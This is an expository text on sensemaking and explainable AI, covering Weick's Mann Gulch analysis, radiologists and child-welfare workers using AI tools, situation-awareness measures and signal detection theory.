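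Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, analyses the fire using Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed on the south side of the gulch and met a ranger who had been fighting the fire alone. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead and worried that the forest near their landing site could be a death trap. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the crew across the gulch and down towards the river while he ate a quick meal. Soon after rejoining them at 5:40 p.m., Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards ahead, moving towards them.

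Dodge turned the men round and led them up a steep, grassy slope. As the flames gained on them, he told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the patch it had burnt, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others, Sallee and Rumsey, escaped through a crevice in the ridge.

Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking in a 1995 book, and the fire can illustrate all of them. People look for *plausibility* rather than accuracy. The 10:00 fire was a plausible story, and the spotters on the aeroplane believed it too. People also build on *extracted cues*, small details that they take to stand for the whole. When one smokejumper took photographs, others concluded that the fire could not be serious. Sensemaking is also *social*, so people can treat a colleague's behaviour as evidence, as they did with the photographs. Later,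 noise, smoke and distance kept the men from checking their impressions with one another.

Sensemaking is also *ongoing*, because people are always in the middle of something, and interruptions stir up emotions that affect what they notice. The crew were walking towards the river and safety when Dodge turned them back, and only he had seen why. Weick doubts that the men could still see themselves as firefighters without their tools, so the order to drop them threatened their *identity*. Sensemaking is *enactive* because people partly create the situation they have to interpret. Dodge lit a fire to create a refuge, but to the others it seemed to block their only way out. Sensemaking is *retrospective* because people understand events by looking back on them. Firefighters have since learned to light escape fires, but Dodge's men had no experience of them to look back on.

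Klein's account explains part of this, since the crew kept a frame too long and Dodge replaced it. But Dodge's new frame did not help his men, which Weick attributes to the breakdown of their roles. Hellman, the second in command, normally walked at the back, repeating orders and checking that everyone understood them. Once he was leading, nobody did that. Weick therefore looks at whom people trust and what they think their job is, while Klein looks mainly at what a person knows and notices. Weick also treats sensemaking as continuous, whereas in Klein's later work surprise usually starts the search for an explanation.

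The evidence for Weick's reading is limited. Dodge was long dead when Maclean began gathering documents, 27 years after the fire, and nobody can ask the men who died what dropping their tools meant to them. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, which fits Weick's view that a group falls apart before it panics, but they may have been lucky in where they reached the ridge. A blog post, *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), asks whether Weick's empirical analyses are right, given how much organisational theory and advice depends on them.

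### Frames on paper and on screens

Most teams also think with documents and displays. In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Simon Attfield, Bob Fields and Chris Baber treat a group and its equipment as one sensemaking system. The system draws on three kinds of resource: knowledge and beliefs, values and goals, and possibilities for action. Any of these may be in one person's head, spread across several people, or written down.

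Their main example is a military exercise that simulated a beach landing. Interceptors listened to enemy radio and reported to a direction finder, who located each transmission and sent an analyst the location, the frequency, the call signs and selected excerpts. The analyst crossed out radio types on a printed table if they could not have used that frequency. The analyst also used a similar table of call signs to narrow down which level of command was speaking. The analyst then sent conclusions to a supervisor, and the resulting priorities went back down the chain so that the interceptors knew what to listen for.

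The printed table is a general frame that describes what military radios are like, and the team applies it to one enemy by crossing out rows. The table lets the team use knowledge that none of its members has, and anyone at the desk can recognise a frequency that fits no row as an anomaly. But the team also inherits any mistakes in the table.

Everyone in this chain passed on less than they knew. The analyst never saw the full messages, and the supervisor saw only selected conclusions. If the analyst had crossed out the wrong row, the supervisor would have had little chance of noticing.

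Some of this loss is deliberate. At a British crime scene, an examiner collects items that pass through an exhibit manager and a forensic scientist before they reach the senior investigator. Ideally the examiner has no theory about who committed the crime, because a theory could bias what gets collected, though experienced examiners think ahead about how a laboratory could test each item. So a good handover need not include everything, but whoever receives a conclusion needs enough of the evidence to question it, which Dodge's men lacked when they were ordered to turn round without being told of the observation behind the order.

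### Weick's properties and explainable AI

An AI system gives people a conclusion, and explainable AI adds some reasons for it. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) argues that improving the explanation will never be enough, because what people take from it depends on who they are and where they work. The paper derives one claim from each of Weick's properties of sensemaking.

| Property | Claim about explanations of an AI system |
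|---|---|
| Identity | People take in the explanation that supports a good view of themselves |
| Social | An explanation's effectiveness depends on the social setting |
| Retrospective | An explanation does harm if it comes before people have thought about the output |
| Enactive | The order in which people see explanations changes what they understand |
| Ongoing | Emotion from an interruption changes what they understand |
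| Extracted cues | Highlighting different parts leads to different understandings |
| Plausibility | People with a plausible explanation do not look for the accurate one |

One of their examples is a radiologist whose software detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays and highlights the areas that influenced its answer. Some of these areas are in the lungs, but others are marks near the edge of the image that depend on how the X-ray was taken. Researchers had found real systems relying on such marks. The radiologist might explain the marks away by supposing that the patient coughed and moved.

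Kaur and colleagues take their remedies from high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which have avoided catastrophe in dangerous work. Their staff look out for small failures, resist simple explanations, watch operations closely, train for emergencies, and defer to whoever knows most, whatever that person's rank. This leads to four designs:

- *Seamful design* exposes complications, for example by showing a doctor patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses.
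- *Inducing skepticism* prompts questions, perhaps by listing the factors that mattered least to the system or flagging cases where it is unsure.
- *Adversarial design* has several people look at the same output in different contexts, so that somebody may object.
- *Continuous monitoring and feedback* lets staff at any level report failures and help maintain the system.

Kaur and colleagues' article is a proposal and includes no experiment, and they say that their example stories do not establish causes. Some of their claims, such as the one about social settings, would be hard to refute. Their claim that explanations can come too early is more useful because an experiment could show it to be wrong. Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe reviewed 114 papers in *Clarity in Complexity* and concluded that users and AI systems build explanations together, but they also propose a framework without testing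 it.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) provide some evidence on the timing claim in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, a study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they spent over 500 hours watching the radiologists work, documented more than 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. In all three departments, the radiologists already had to form their own judgment before looking at the result from an AI tool, which gave no reasons. The tool disagreed with them in most cases.

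The chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, investigated these disagreements by zooming in on the spot the tool had marked, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. One doctor rejected one of three marks he had not expected and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the doctors could not question the tool and examined the patient's scans instead.

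The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the tool's marks after a quick look. Each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each on average, and years of false alarms had convinced them that checking was not worth the time. The paediatric radiologists used a tool that estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. They used a textbook to judge age in whole years, and could not see how the tool produced an estimate like 11 years and 8 months. When one doctor judged a child's bones to be 8 or 9 years old and the tool estimated nearly 10, she rechecked the X-ray and the textbook, found nothing new and kept her answer.

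So having people think first does not guarantee that they will think again when the AI disagrees. This evidence does not directly test the claim by Kaur and colleagues, because these tools offered no explanations, but it suggests that people also need time and more information to examine. The chest radiologists had a detailed scan that they could view in many ways, while the paediatric radiologists had a single image. Seamful design could provide more information, but a breast radiologist with three minutes per patient might not have time to use it.

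The three departments differed in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from the study which difference mattered most. Lebovitz and colleagues also lacked long-term results for the patients, and the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore their tool. The researchers describe it as close to automation when people do not relate the AI's result to their own judgment. That description fits doctors who accept every result from the tool, but a doctor who ignores the tool is in effect working without AI.

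### Risk scores in child protection

Child-protection workers face a similar problem when a risk score disagrees with what they know about a family. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 survey in which 26 US states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them. It also points out that risk scores are based on patterns in earlier cases, whereas child welfare services traditionally looked at the individual family.

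In Allegheny County, hotline workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) explains that workers hear the caller's account and can consult hundreds of items of administrative data, too many to use systematically for each call. The county's tool condenses those data into one score for the likelihood of harmful outcomes in the following months. For a time, a glitch caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could not have recognised a wrong score from the number alone, so they were presumably using the call or the records.

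*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes another study of the same tool, in which workers relied more on the family's circumstances than on the predicted risk. The tool's prediction did not quite match the decision they had to make, so a worker may reasonably set aside a high long-term risk score when the present allegation is minor, even if the score is accurate.

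A risk score can also give a different picture of a family from the caseworkers' notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) compared scores from a risk assessment that over 30 states had adopted with notes by caseworkers who used it. The scores did not reflect what the notes said about family risk. This doesn't establish which was more accurate, but a colleague who receives only the score will start from a different account of the family than the one in the notes.

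Two randomised trials provide better evidence about what happens to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to workers or hidden. Workers discussed each referral as a group, and someone read the score aloud when it was available. An early draft of the paper reported potentially beneficial effects on repeat allegations, disparities between Black and white families, and which families received visits.

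According to the same draft, workers who saw the tool's scores were less likely to investigate high-risk families than those who did not, and more likely to investigate low-risk ones. Perhaps the score summarised the records, so the group could concentrate on the allegation itself.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Here the supervisors who saw scores did act on them. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Later reports are an imperfect measure of harm because they depend on someone noticing it and calling.

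Both trials found signs of benefit, although workers used the scores differently. Whether people follow a score is therefore a poor measure of whether it helps them. The trials provide less evidence about why the scores helped. Finding out would take close study of the group discussions.

### Building a causal model together

In these workplaces the AI produced a result and people did the sensemaking. Jain (2025) argues in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* that AI agents should take part in the sensemaking too. An agent and its user would build, criticise and revise a shared model of their goals and of what causes what.

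Jain's example is an invented AI agent, Lev, that assists a physics teacher, Dr. Di. A student, Ty, keeps misapplying Newton's third law. An ordinary assistant would assign a worksheet, but Lev notices that Ty's diagrams are correct while her verbal explanations are wrong, and suggests to Dr. Di that Ty's difficulty may be with the language. They test the idea together, and Lev remembers the result for later lessons.

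Jain sketches what such an agent might learn to maximise:

J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the expected reward for doing the task well, with γ making later rewards count for less. The second term subtracts a penalty for the distance between the agent's and the person's causal models (d_W), and the third subtracts a penalty for the distance between their goals (d_G). The two λs weight these penalties.

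This formula can reward agreement on a mistake. Suppose Dr. Di wrongly believes that Ty just needs more practice. Lev can reduce d_W by correcting her, by adopting her mistake or by persuading her of a mistake of its own. Only the task reward differs between these cases, and it may not arrive until an exam weeks later. Jain recognises the danger and says that the agent should keep its own hypotheses and respectfully contest the teacher's view when the evidence is against it. But the formula has no term for useful disagreement, and Jain leaves finding one to future research.

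Jain's paper is a research agenda that covers the mathematics, ways to measure shared understanding, simulated worlds for training, lasting memory, and rules for when an agent should disagree. Jain has not built Lev or collected any data, and concedes that a language model with the right prompt can already imitate Lev's side of such a conversation. It is still untested whether training can make agents do this reliably, and whether people then make better decisions.

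The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar advocate a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). AI might handle some kinds of case alone and leave others to people. Rajpurkar, who has a company in the field, also told Radiology Today that most evidence on how AI biases radiologists comes from narrow tools, and that more general systems might work with people in new ways. Separate roles would spare radiologists from reconciling two opinions on every scan. Handovers would still occur, because some patients will move from one category to the other, and the radiologist who takes over such a case will need to know what the AI detected and ruled out.

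## Measuring how well a person understands a situation or a machine

To check whether a radiologist understands a case she has taken over from an AI system, a hospital could ask how well she feels she understands it, test her on the details, or watch what she does when something doesn't fit. These methods can give quite different results. Researchers who study pilots and other operators have compared the first two at length as measures of situation awareness.

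### Three measures of situation awareness

Endsley proposed the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988. A person works through a simulated task, such as flying an aeroplane. The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the person cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks about the situation. For the crew of Flight 447, questions at Endsley's three levels might have been "What is your altitude?", "Is the wing stalled?" and "If you hold the nose where it is, will you be higher or lower in a minute?" The researcher marks the answers against the simulator's records or an expert's answers, and ideally scores each level or question separately.

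In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the displays stay visible. The researcher asks one question at a time, such as "Which of these two aircraft is lower?", and records whether the answer is right and how long it took. The person can put off a question until they are ready for it. Someone who understands the situation should either know the answer or know where to look, so a slow correct answer suggests weaker awareness than a quick one.

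The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor introduced in 1990, relies on people's own judgment. After the task, they rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three ratings concern their understanding (U), such as how good their information was. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), such as its complexity, and four concern the attention they could supply (S), such as their spare mental capacity. The score is:

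SART = U − (D − S)

Suppose a pilot's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 18 for demand and 16 for supply, which gives a score of 13. On a calmer day, demand falls to 9 and the other totals stay the same. The score rises to 22, although the pilot reports no better understanding than before.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brings together fourteen earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 measures. Much of its evidence on these three tests comes from two meta-analyses by Endsley. In the 2021 meta-analysis, she counted how often each test detected a difference that researchers had expected, for example between two cockpit displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64 per cent of a smaller set. SAGAT's figure rose to 94 per cent when she counted only studies that had used it as intended, with freezes during the task and enough participants.

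These percentages are calculated as if every expected difference were real, so a test that correctly found no difference between two equally good displays would count as a failure. Journals also tend to prefer positive results. But both problems affect SPAM as well, so they don't obviously explain why SAGAT did better.

Endsley found that SAGAT, which freezes a task to ask questions, was less disruptive than SPAM, which asks them while the task continues. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, while 6 of 15 found such an effect for SPAM. This may be because a pilot answering a SPAM question still has to fly. Other reviewers call SAGAT intrusive, partly because nobody can freeze a real operation, and one construction study found SPAM less intrusive. But SPAM scores tend to vary with workload, and people can wait for a quiet moment to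 answer, so researchers may learn least about the busy moments when awareness is most likely to fail.

SART has the weakest support. Most studies found no significant correlation between its scores and SAGAT's. Endsley thinks self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. In one study, people with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. People may also rate their awareness higher after a task that went well, whatever they knew at the time.

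The 2026 reviewers tentatively recommend SAGAT as the best current practice. But Endsley, who invented SAGAT, also carried out the meta-analyses that favour it, and there is little evidence on whether its scores are consistent. SAGAT scores did not predict performance in sport, where physical ability also matters. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) reports a moderate association between awareness and performance across 87 studies of various tasks. An older review by Salmon and colleagues, *Situation awareness measurement*, found no valid and reliable measure for military command and control.

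### What a snapshot leaves out

A SAGAT score measures what a person knows when the screen goes blank. Two student pilots who are drifting east over Ohio, as Joe was, and who both say they are on course would get the same mark for that answer. But one may already be uneasy about the runways and ready to change her mind at the next mismatch, while the other would explain away the Ohio River as well. The score doesn't distinguish them, because it records their current explanation and not what would make them give it up.

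A researcher could freeze the task several times to see when the answers change, but the questions themselves may change them. Asking the crew of Flight 447 "Is the wing stalled?" would have suggested the explanation they seem to have missed. An open question, such as "What is happening to the aeroplane?", suggests less but is harder to mark.

### Measuring how people revise an explanation

Researchers can study the process itself by asking people to think aloud and then sorting what they say into categories such as elaborating and questioning a frame, as Klein Associates did with Army officers. This method can reveal doubts that a person never acts on, but it is slow, and two raters may sort the same remark differently.

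Raters will also agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the raters agreed and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the Afghan governor experiment, the raters had 56 per cent agreement on suspending judgment, which gives a kappa of only .12 if chance would produce 50 per cent.

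Having to talk can also affect how people think. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide by Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman, points out that people learn by explaining things to themselves. Someone who has to put an explanation into words may notice a gap they would otherwise have missed.

A more direct measure is how long a person takes to abandon a false explanation that the researcher has planted. Suppose a simulated child is short of breath from pneumonia, but the referral note and an AI system's output both point to heart failure. The physician then learns, at set times, that the child has a fever, that the heart is a normal size on the X-ray, and that the heart ultrasound is normal. The researcher measures the time from the first of these contrary findings until the physician stops treating heart failure as the leading explanation, and counts the findings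 that the physician explains away.

The researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as abandoning an explanation, since a physician may voice doubts long before changing the treatment. Some physicians will never abandon the explanation, and leaving them out would make the group look quicker than it was. If three physicians take 1, 2 and 4 minutes and two still believe the patient has heart failure when the session ends, the average for those who changed their minds is 2.3 minutes, while the median for all five is 4 minutes.

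Scoring speed alone would also reward people who give up explanations too easily. Rudolph's vagabonding doctors, who moved from one diagnosis to the next, might do very well on this test. The researcher therefore needs some cases in which the first explanation is right but a stray finding seems to contradict it. A good physician should keep the first explanation in those cases and drop it in the others.

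Researchers can also record what people ask after an anomaly, as Sieck and colleagues did with the empty school bus. Scoring each question by whether its answer could separate the competing explanations would be better than counting questions, which would favour talkative people. "Is the heart enlarged?" helps to distinguish heart failure from pneumonia, whereas "When did the child arrive?" probably doesn't.

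The 2023 guide includes a short checklist where users who ask an AI system for an explanation tick their reasons, such as wanting to know what the system will do next, or having been surprised and wanting to know what they missed. It can't be used to find out why other users don't ask. They may already understand the system, but they may also feel overwhelmed by detail, be embarrassed by how little they know, or have no easy way to ask.

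### Finding out how people think an AI system works

A person's mental model of an AI system includes beliefs about what it does, why it does it and when it fails. Users can't always put these beliefs into words, so researchers usually give them tasks. In a *self-explanation* task, users explain the system in their own words. In a *nearest-neighbour* task, they choose the explanation closest to what they believe. They can also draw a diagram of how the system works, or look for errors that the researcher has put into an explanation. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people gave reasons why an AI system might fail.

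A researcher can score an explanation by breaking it into separate statements and comparing them with an expert's. The 2023 guide does this with a car's cruise control. The expert's explanation contains six statements, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft and that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who gives three of the six has a model that is 50 per cent complete. The percentage stays the same if the user also gives four false statements, so the researcher should count errors separately.

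In a *prediction* task, users say what the system will do in a new case, how confident they are, and why. If a system approves 90 per cent of loan applications, someone who knows nothing else about it can score 90 per cent by always predicting approval. The test should therefore include cases where the system does something unusual or makes a mistake. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest interviewing people after prediction tasks to learn how they made their predictions.

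Different tasks can give different impressions of how well a person understands something. The 2023 guide cites one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated factory process well with a limited or even mistaken understanding of it. The guide therefore recommends using more than one method. It suggests that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for this part of a study. That seems reasonable for discovering common misconceptions, but not for estimating how common they are.

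In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods with a real car on a private track. They had modified the car's planning software so that it chose its path using only scores for concepts such as "Close to another vehicle", which it also displayed. Safety drivers thought aloud when the car surprised them. At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the reason. The display showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The car still stopped there after the team removed the cone.

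In the most instructive case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the "Close to cyclist" score stayed below 1 per cent, and the driver grew more cautious and started the tests at lower speeds. The team later found that the planning software received no information about cyclists, and that a separate emergency system had been braking to prevent a collision. A driver who thought the planner could detect cyclists would have scored full marks for predicting that the car would stop, but asking the driver why it stopped would have exposed the mistake.

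Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of these events to 9 drivers and engineers from Motional, the company that worked on the car, and to 30 people recruited online. Everyone chose an explanation for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, before and after seeing the concept scores. After seeing the scores, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others chose better explanations, and people whose explanations improved more also tended to improve more at predicting. Some of the gain may have come from considering the same event twice, since the study compared each person's first and second answers.

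### A situation awareness test for AI systems

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, adapt Endsley's three levels to what a person knows about an AI system. Perception becomes knowing what the system did, and comprehension becomes knowing why. Projection becomes knowing what it will do next, or what it would do in other circumstances. This includes predicting the output from a changed input and working out which input would produce a desired output.

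They propose testing this knowledge in the style of SAGAT. The researcher works out what decisions the person has to make, lists what they need to know about the system for each one, and then freezes the task to ask about it. For the physician whose AI system has diagnosed heart failure, the questions might be:

- *What:* Did the system use today's scan or only the earlier one?
- *Why:* Which finding counted most towards heart failure?
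- *What if:* Would the diagnosis change if the heart were a normal size?

Starting from the person's decisions keeps out of the test any facts about the system that the physician has no use for. But the "why" questions are harder to mark than questions about a cockpit. A simulator stores the true altitude, but there may be no agreed account of why a large neural network produced a diagnosis. If the researcher marks answers against the system's own explanation, a physician can get full marks by memorising an explanation that is wrong. Kenny and colleagues partly avoided this problem because they knew that the concept scores determined the car's choice, but those scores did not explain why the software had detected a vehicle that wasn't there.

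*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes one such test, with three multiple-choice questions for each level and two to four options per question. A person's score at each level can therefore take only four values, and someone who guesses will get between a quarter and a half right on average. Kenny and colleagues also measured situation awareness, in an online study of 100 people who watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Explanations improved awareness when the car did something surprising, and did not reduce it when the car behaved as expected.

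### Satisfaction and trust

Many studies of explainable AI rely on users' opinions of the explanations. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), the earlier version of the 2023 guide, separates two kinds of opinion. *Goodness* is a judgment about the explanation itself, such as whether it is clear and precise. Researchers who did not build the system can make this judgment with a checklist. *Satisfaction* is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it.

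Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale contains statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail", and users mark how much they agree. To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of AI researchers whether each one was essential to measuring satisfaction. People who agreed more strongly with one statement tended to agree more strongly with the others (Cronbach's alpha was .86), which suggests that the statements measure something in common but does not show that they measure understanding.

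Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology, and the good ones averaged 42.75 points, compared with 30.00 for the bad. The paper reports a p-value below .08, but its F statistic of .455 would mean a p-value of about .5. An F of 4.55 would match the reported p-value, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

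Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but they used only eight raters, and the bad explanations were sparse, partly irrelevant and partly false. A harder test would compare a true explanation with a false one that was just as detailed and fluent. If users were equally satisfied with both, the scale would still measure satisfaction correctly, but it would not be a reliable way to judge whether users understood.

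Trust scales need similar care. The 2023 guide has one with eight statements, including "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A user who correctly believes that a system is right 90 per cent of the time should disagree, and so would score lower than someone who wrongly thinks it infallible. According to the guide, people can have good reasons to trust or mistrust a system, and may trust it for one task but not another. A researcher therefore needs to know how well the system performs each task before deciding whether a user's trust is too high or too low.

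### Whether people understand as well as they feel they do

The SART results suggest that people are poor judges of their own awareness, and studies of AI explanations suggest the same about understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental models, presumably because they had discovered gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil found much the same for everyday devices. These findings suggest that researchers should at least ask for ratings after a test rather than before it.

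Explanations may widen the gap between how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues warn that more explanatory material can make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding. A persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis could therefore leave a physician worse off than no explanation.

Shymanski and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues found neither people's opinions nor tests of their mental models to be good predictors of how well they performed together with an AI system. A physician who understands how a diagnostic system works might still be too busy to check its output, while another who knows little about the system might catch its errors because she knows a great deal about sick children.

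Feelings of understanding are still worth measuring for some purposes. If the plausibility transition model correctly describes when people stop looking for an explanation, a satisfaction rating may help predict when users will stop asking questions.

### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Two people can make the same number of errors on a performance test but make different kinds. Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes.

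Suppose physicians review an AI system's diagnoses, and "yes" means "this diagnosis is wrong". The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong diagnoses that a physician says are wrong. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right diagnoses that the physician says are wrong. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, who use the theory to compare decision aids, give these formulas for sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c):

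d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of the middle, so Z(.50) is 0. Z(.70) is about .52 because 70 per cent of the area lies to the left of that point, and Z(.20) is about −.84.

The theory assumes that every diagnosis seems wrong to the physician to some degree, and that incorrect diagnoses seem more wrong on average than correct ones. Some correct diagnoses still seem more wrong than some incorrect ones, so the physician has to set a threshold for challenging the system. The distance between the two averages is d', and c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. A physician with a positive c therefore needs stronger evidence to challenge the system than one with a negative c.

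Here are two physicians who each review 100 wrong diagnoses and 100 right ones:

| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | .70 | .80 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | .20 | .30 |
| Correct judgments | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | +.16 | −.16 |

For Physician A, d' is .52 + .84, or about 1.37 using unrounded values, and c is −0.5 × (.52 − .84), or +.16. The physicians are equally accurate and equally good at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. But A accepts 30 wrong diagnoses and challenges 20 right ones, while B accepts 20 wrong ones and challenges 30 right ones.

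A and B are equally accurate only when the system is right and wrong equally often. Suppose it is wrong in only 100 of 1,000 diagnoses. If A and B still catch wrong diagnoses and challenge right ones at the same rates, A is correct 79 per cent of the time and B only 71 per cent, although neither has become better or worse at spotting errors. B catches ten more wrong diagnoses than A but also challenges 90 more right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a missed error is and how long a check takes, and neither accuracy nor d' measures these.

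Researchers could use the same formulas with planted explanations. If "yes" means abandoning the current explanation, c is high for someone who keeps right and wrong explanations alike, and low for someone who drops both at the first difficulty. A high d' means the person mostly drops the wrong ones and keeps the right ones. Estimating d' would take many cases per person, which is hard to arrange when each case is a long simulation. With only a few cases, a person's rates may also be 0 or 100 per cent, for which Z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust them slightly.

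### Choosing a measure

| Question about the person | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Do they know what is happening now? | SAGAT, or SPAM if the task cannot stop |
| How demanding did the situation feel, and how well did they feel they understood it? | SART |
| How do they build and revise explanations? | Coded thinking aloud |
| Will they give up a wrong explanation in time? | Time to abandon a planted one, with true ones for comparison |
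| Do they look for what would settle the matter? | Questions asked after an anomaly |
| Do they know why an AI system behaves as it does? | Self-explanation or nearest-neighbour task |
| Can they anticipate what it will do? | Prediction task that includes its failures |
| Do they feel that its explanation is enough? | Satisfaction scale |
| Do they feel able to rely on it? | Trust scale, compared with how the system performs |
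| Can they tell its right outputs from its wrong ones? | d' |
| How readily do they challenge it? | c |

A hospital that wants its physicians to catch an AI system's errors should probably start by measuring their d' and c on past cases whose correct diagnosis is now known. If d' is low, testing the physicians' mental models and recording them thinking aloud may help show what they are missing. If d' is high but c is too high, the physicians can already tell which diagnoses are doubtful, but they need more time or encouragement to challenge them, and more training on how the system works would do little to help.

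## What people do with explanations of an AI system's output

A physician who reviews an AI system's diagnosis has to make sense of both the patient's condition and the system's output. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that explainable AI mostly helps the physician understand the output, although the physician's job is to work out what is wrong with the patient.

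Miller divides each problem into the same four parts. There is an event that needs explaining, and the person thinks of hypotheses, looks for evidence and makes a judgment. For the child who is short of breath, the two problems might look like this:

| | The child | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The child is short of breath | The output is "heart failure" |
| Hypotheses | Heart failure, pneumonia, asthma | The system relied on the size of the heart, an old scan or the referral note |
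| Evidence | Examination, X-ray, ultrasound | The system's explanation, its inputs, its past mistakes |
| Judgment | How likely each condition is | What led to the output |

Knowing whether an AI system's output is correct is not enough to judge how the system reached it. A system can reach the right diagnosis because of an irrelevant mark on an X-ray, or the wrong one after weighing the findings much as a good cardiologist would.

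Knowing what led to an output can change how much a physician should rely on it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she thinks a child has a 20 per cent chance of heart failure, and knows that the system returns "heart failure" nine times as often for children who have it as for children who don't. By Bayes' rule, that output should raise her estimate to about 69 per cent. If she then finds out that the system just repeated the referral note, which she had already taken into account, her estimate should go back to 20 per cent because the output gave her no new evidence. It shouldn't fall any lower, because she has learned nothing that counts against heart failure.

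The two columns also overlap more than Miller's comparison suggests. An explanation such as "enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs" is about the output, but it also mentions findings that the physician can check in the child. However, the selection of findings is one-sided. As Miller points out, the usual kind of explanation gives the evidence for the system's answer and against the alternatives, but little that might favour an alternative.

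### Abduction

In both columns the physician forms hypotheses that would explain an observation, such as an enlarged heart, and judges which is most plausible. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abduction. It differs from deduction, which applies a general rule to a case, and from induction, which infers a general rule from many cases.

Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, give a standard logical version, which comes from John and Susan Josephson:

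1. D is a collection of facts.
2. H would explain D if it were true.
3. No other hypothesis explains D as well as H does.
4. Therefore, H is probably true.

The third line is the hardest to establish, because people can compare H only with hypotheses they have thought of. The planners in Kosovo could have followed these four lines in good faith and concluded that the students were afraid.

Peirce described abduction as a process that takes time, in which a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible explanations, judges how plausible they are, settles on one and then continues to test it. Hoffman and colleagues find this consistent with the data/frame model. The main difference they see is that Peirce's steps follow a fixed order, whereas the data/frame model is a loop.

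In the full Peircean account, a person compares more than one explanation. But Captain B. had only one theory of the helicopter collision at a time, and in the plausibility transition model a person can stop at the first story that feels good enough. Peirce's account may therefore describe careful reasoning better than it describes what people usually do.

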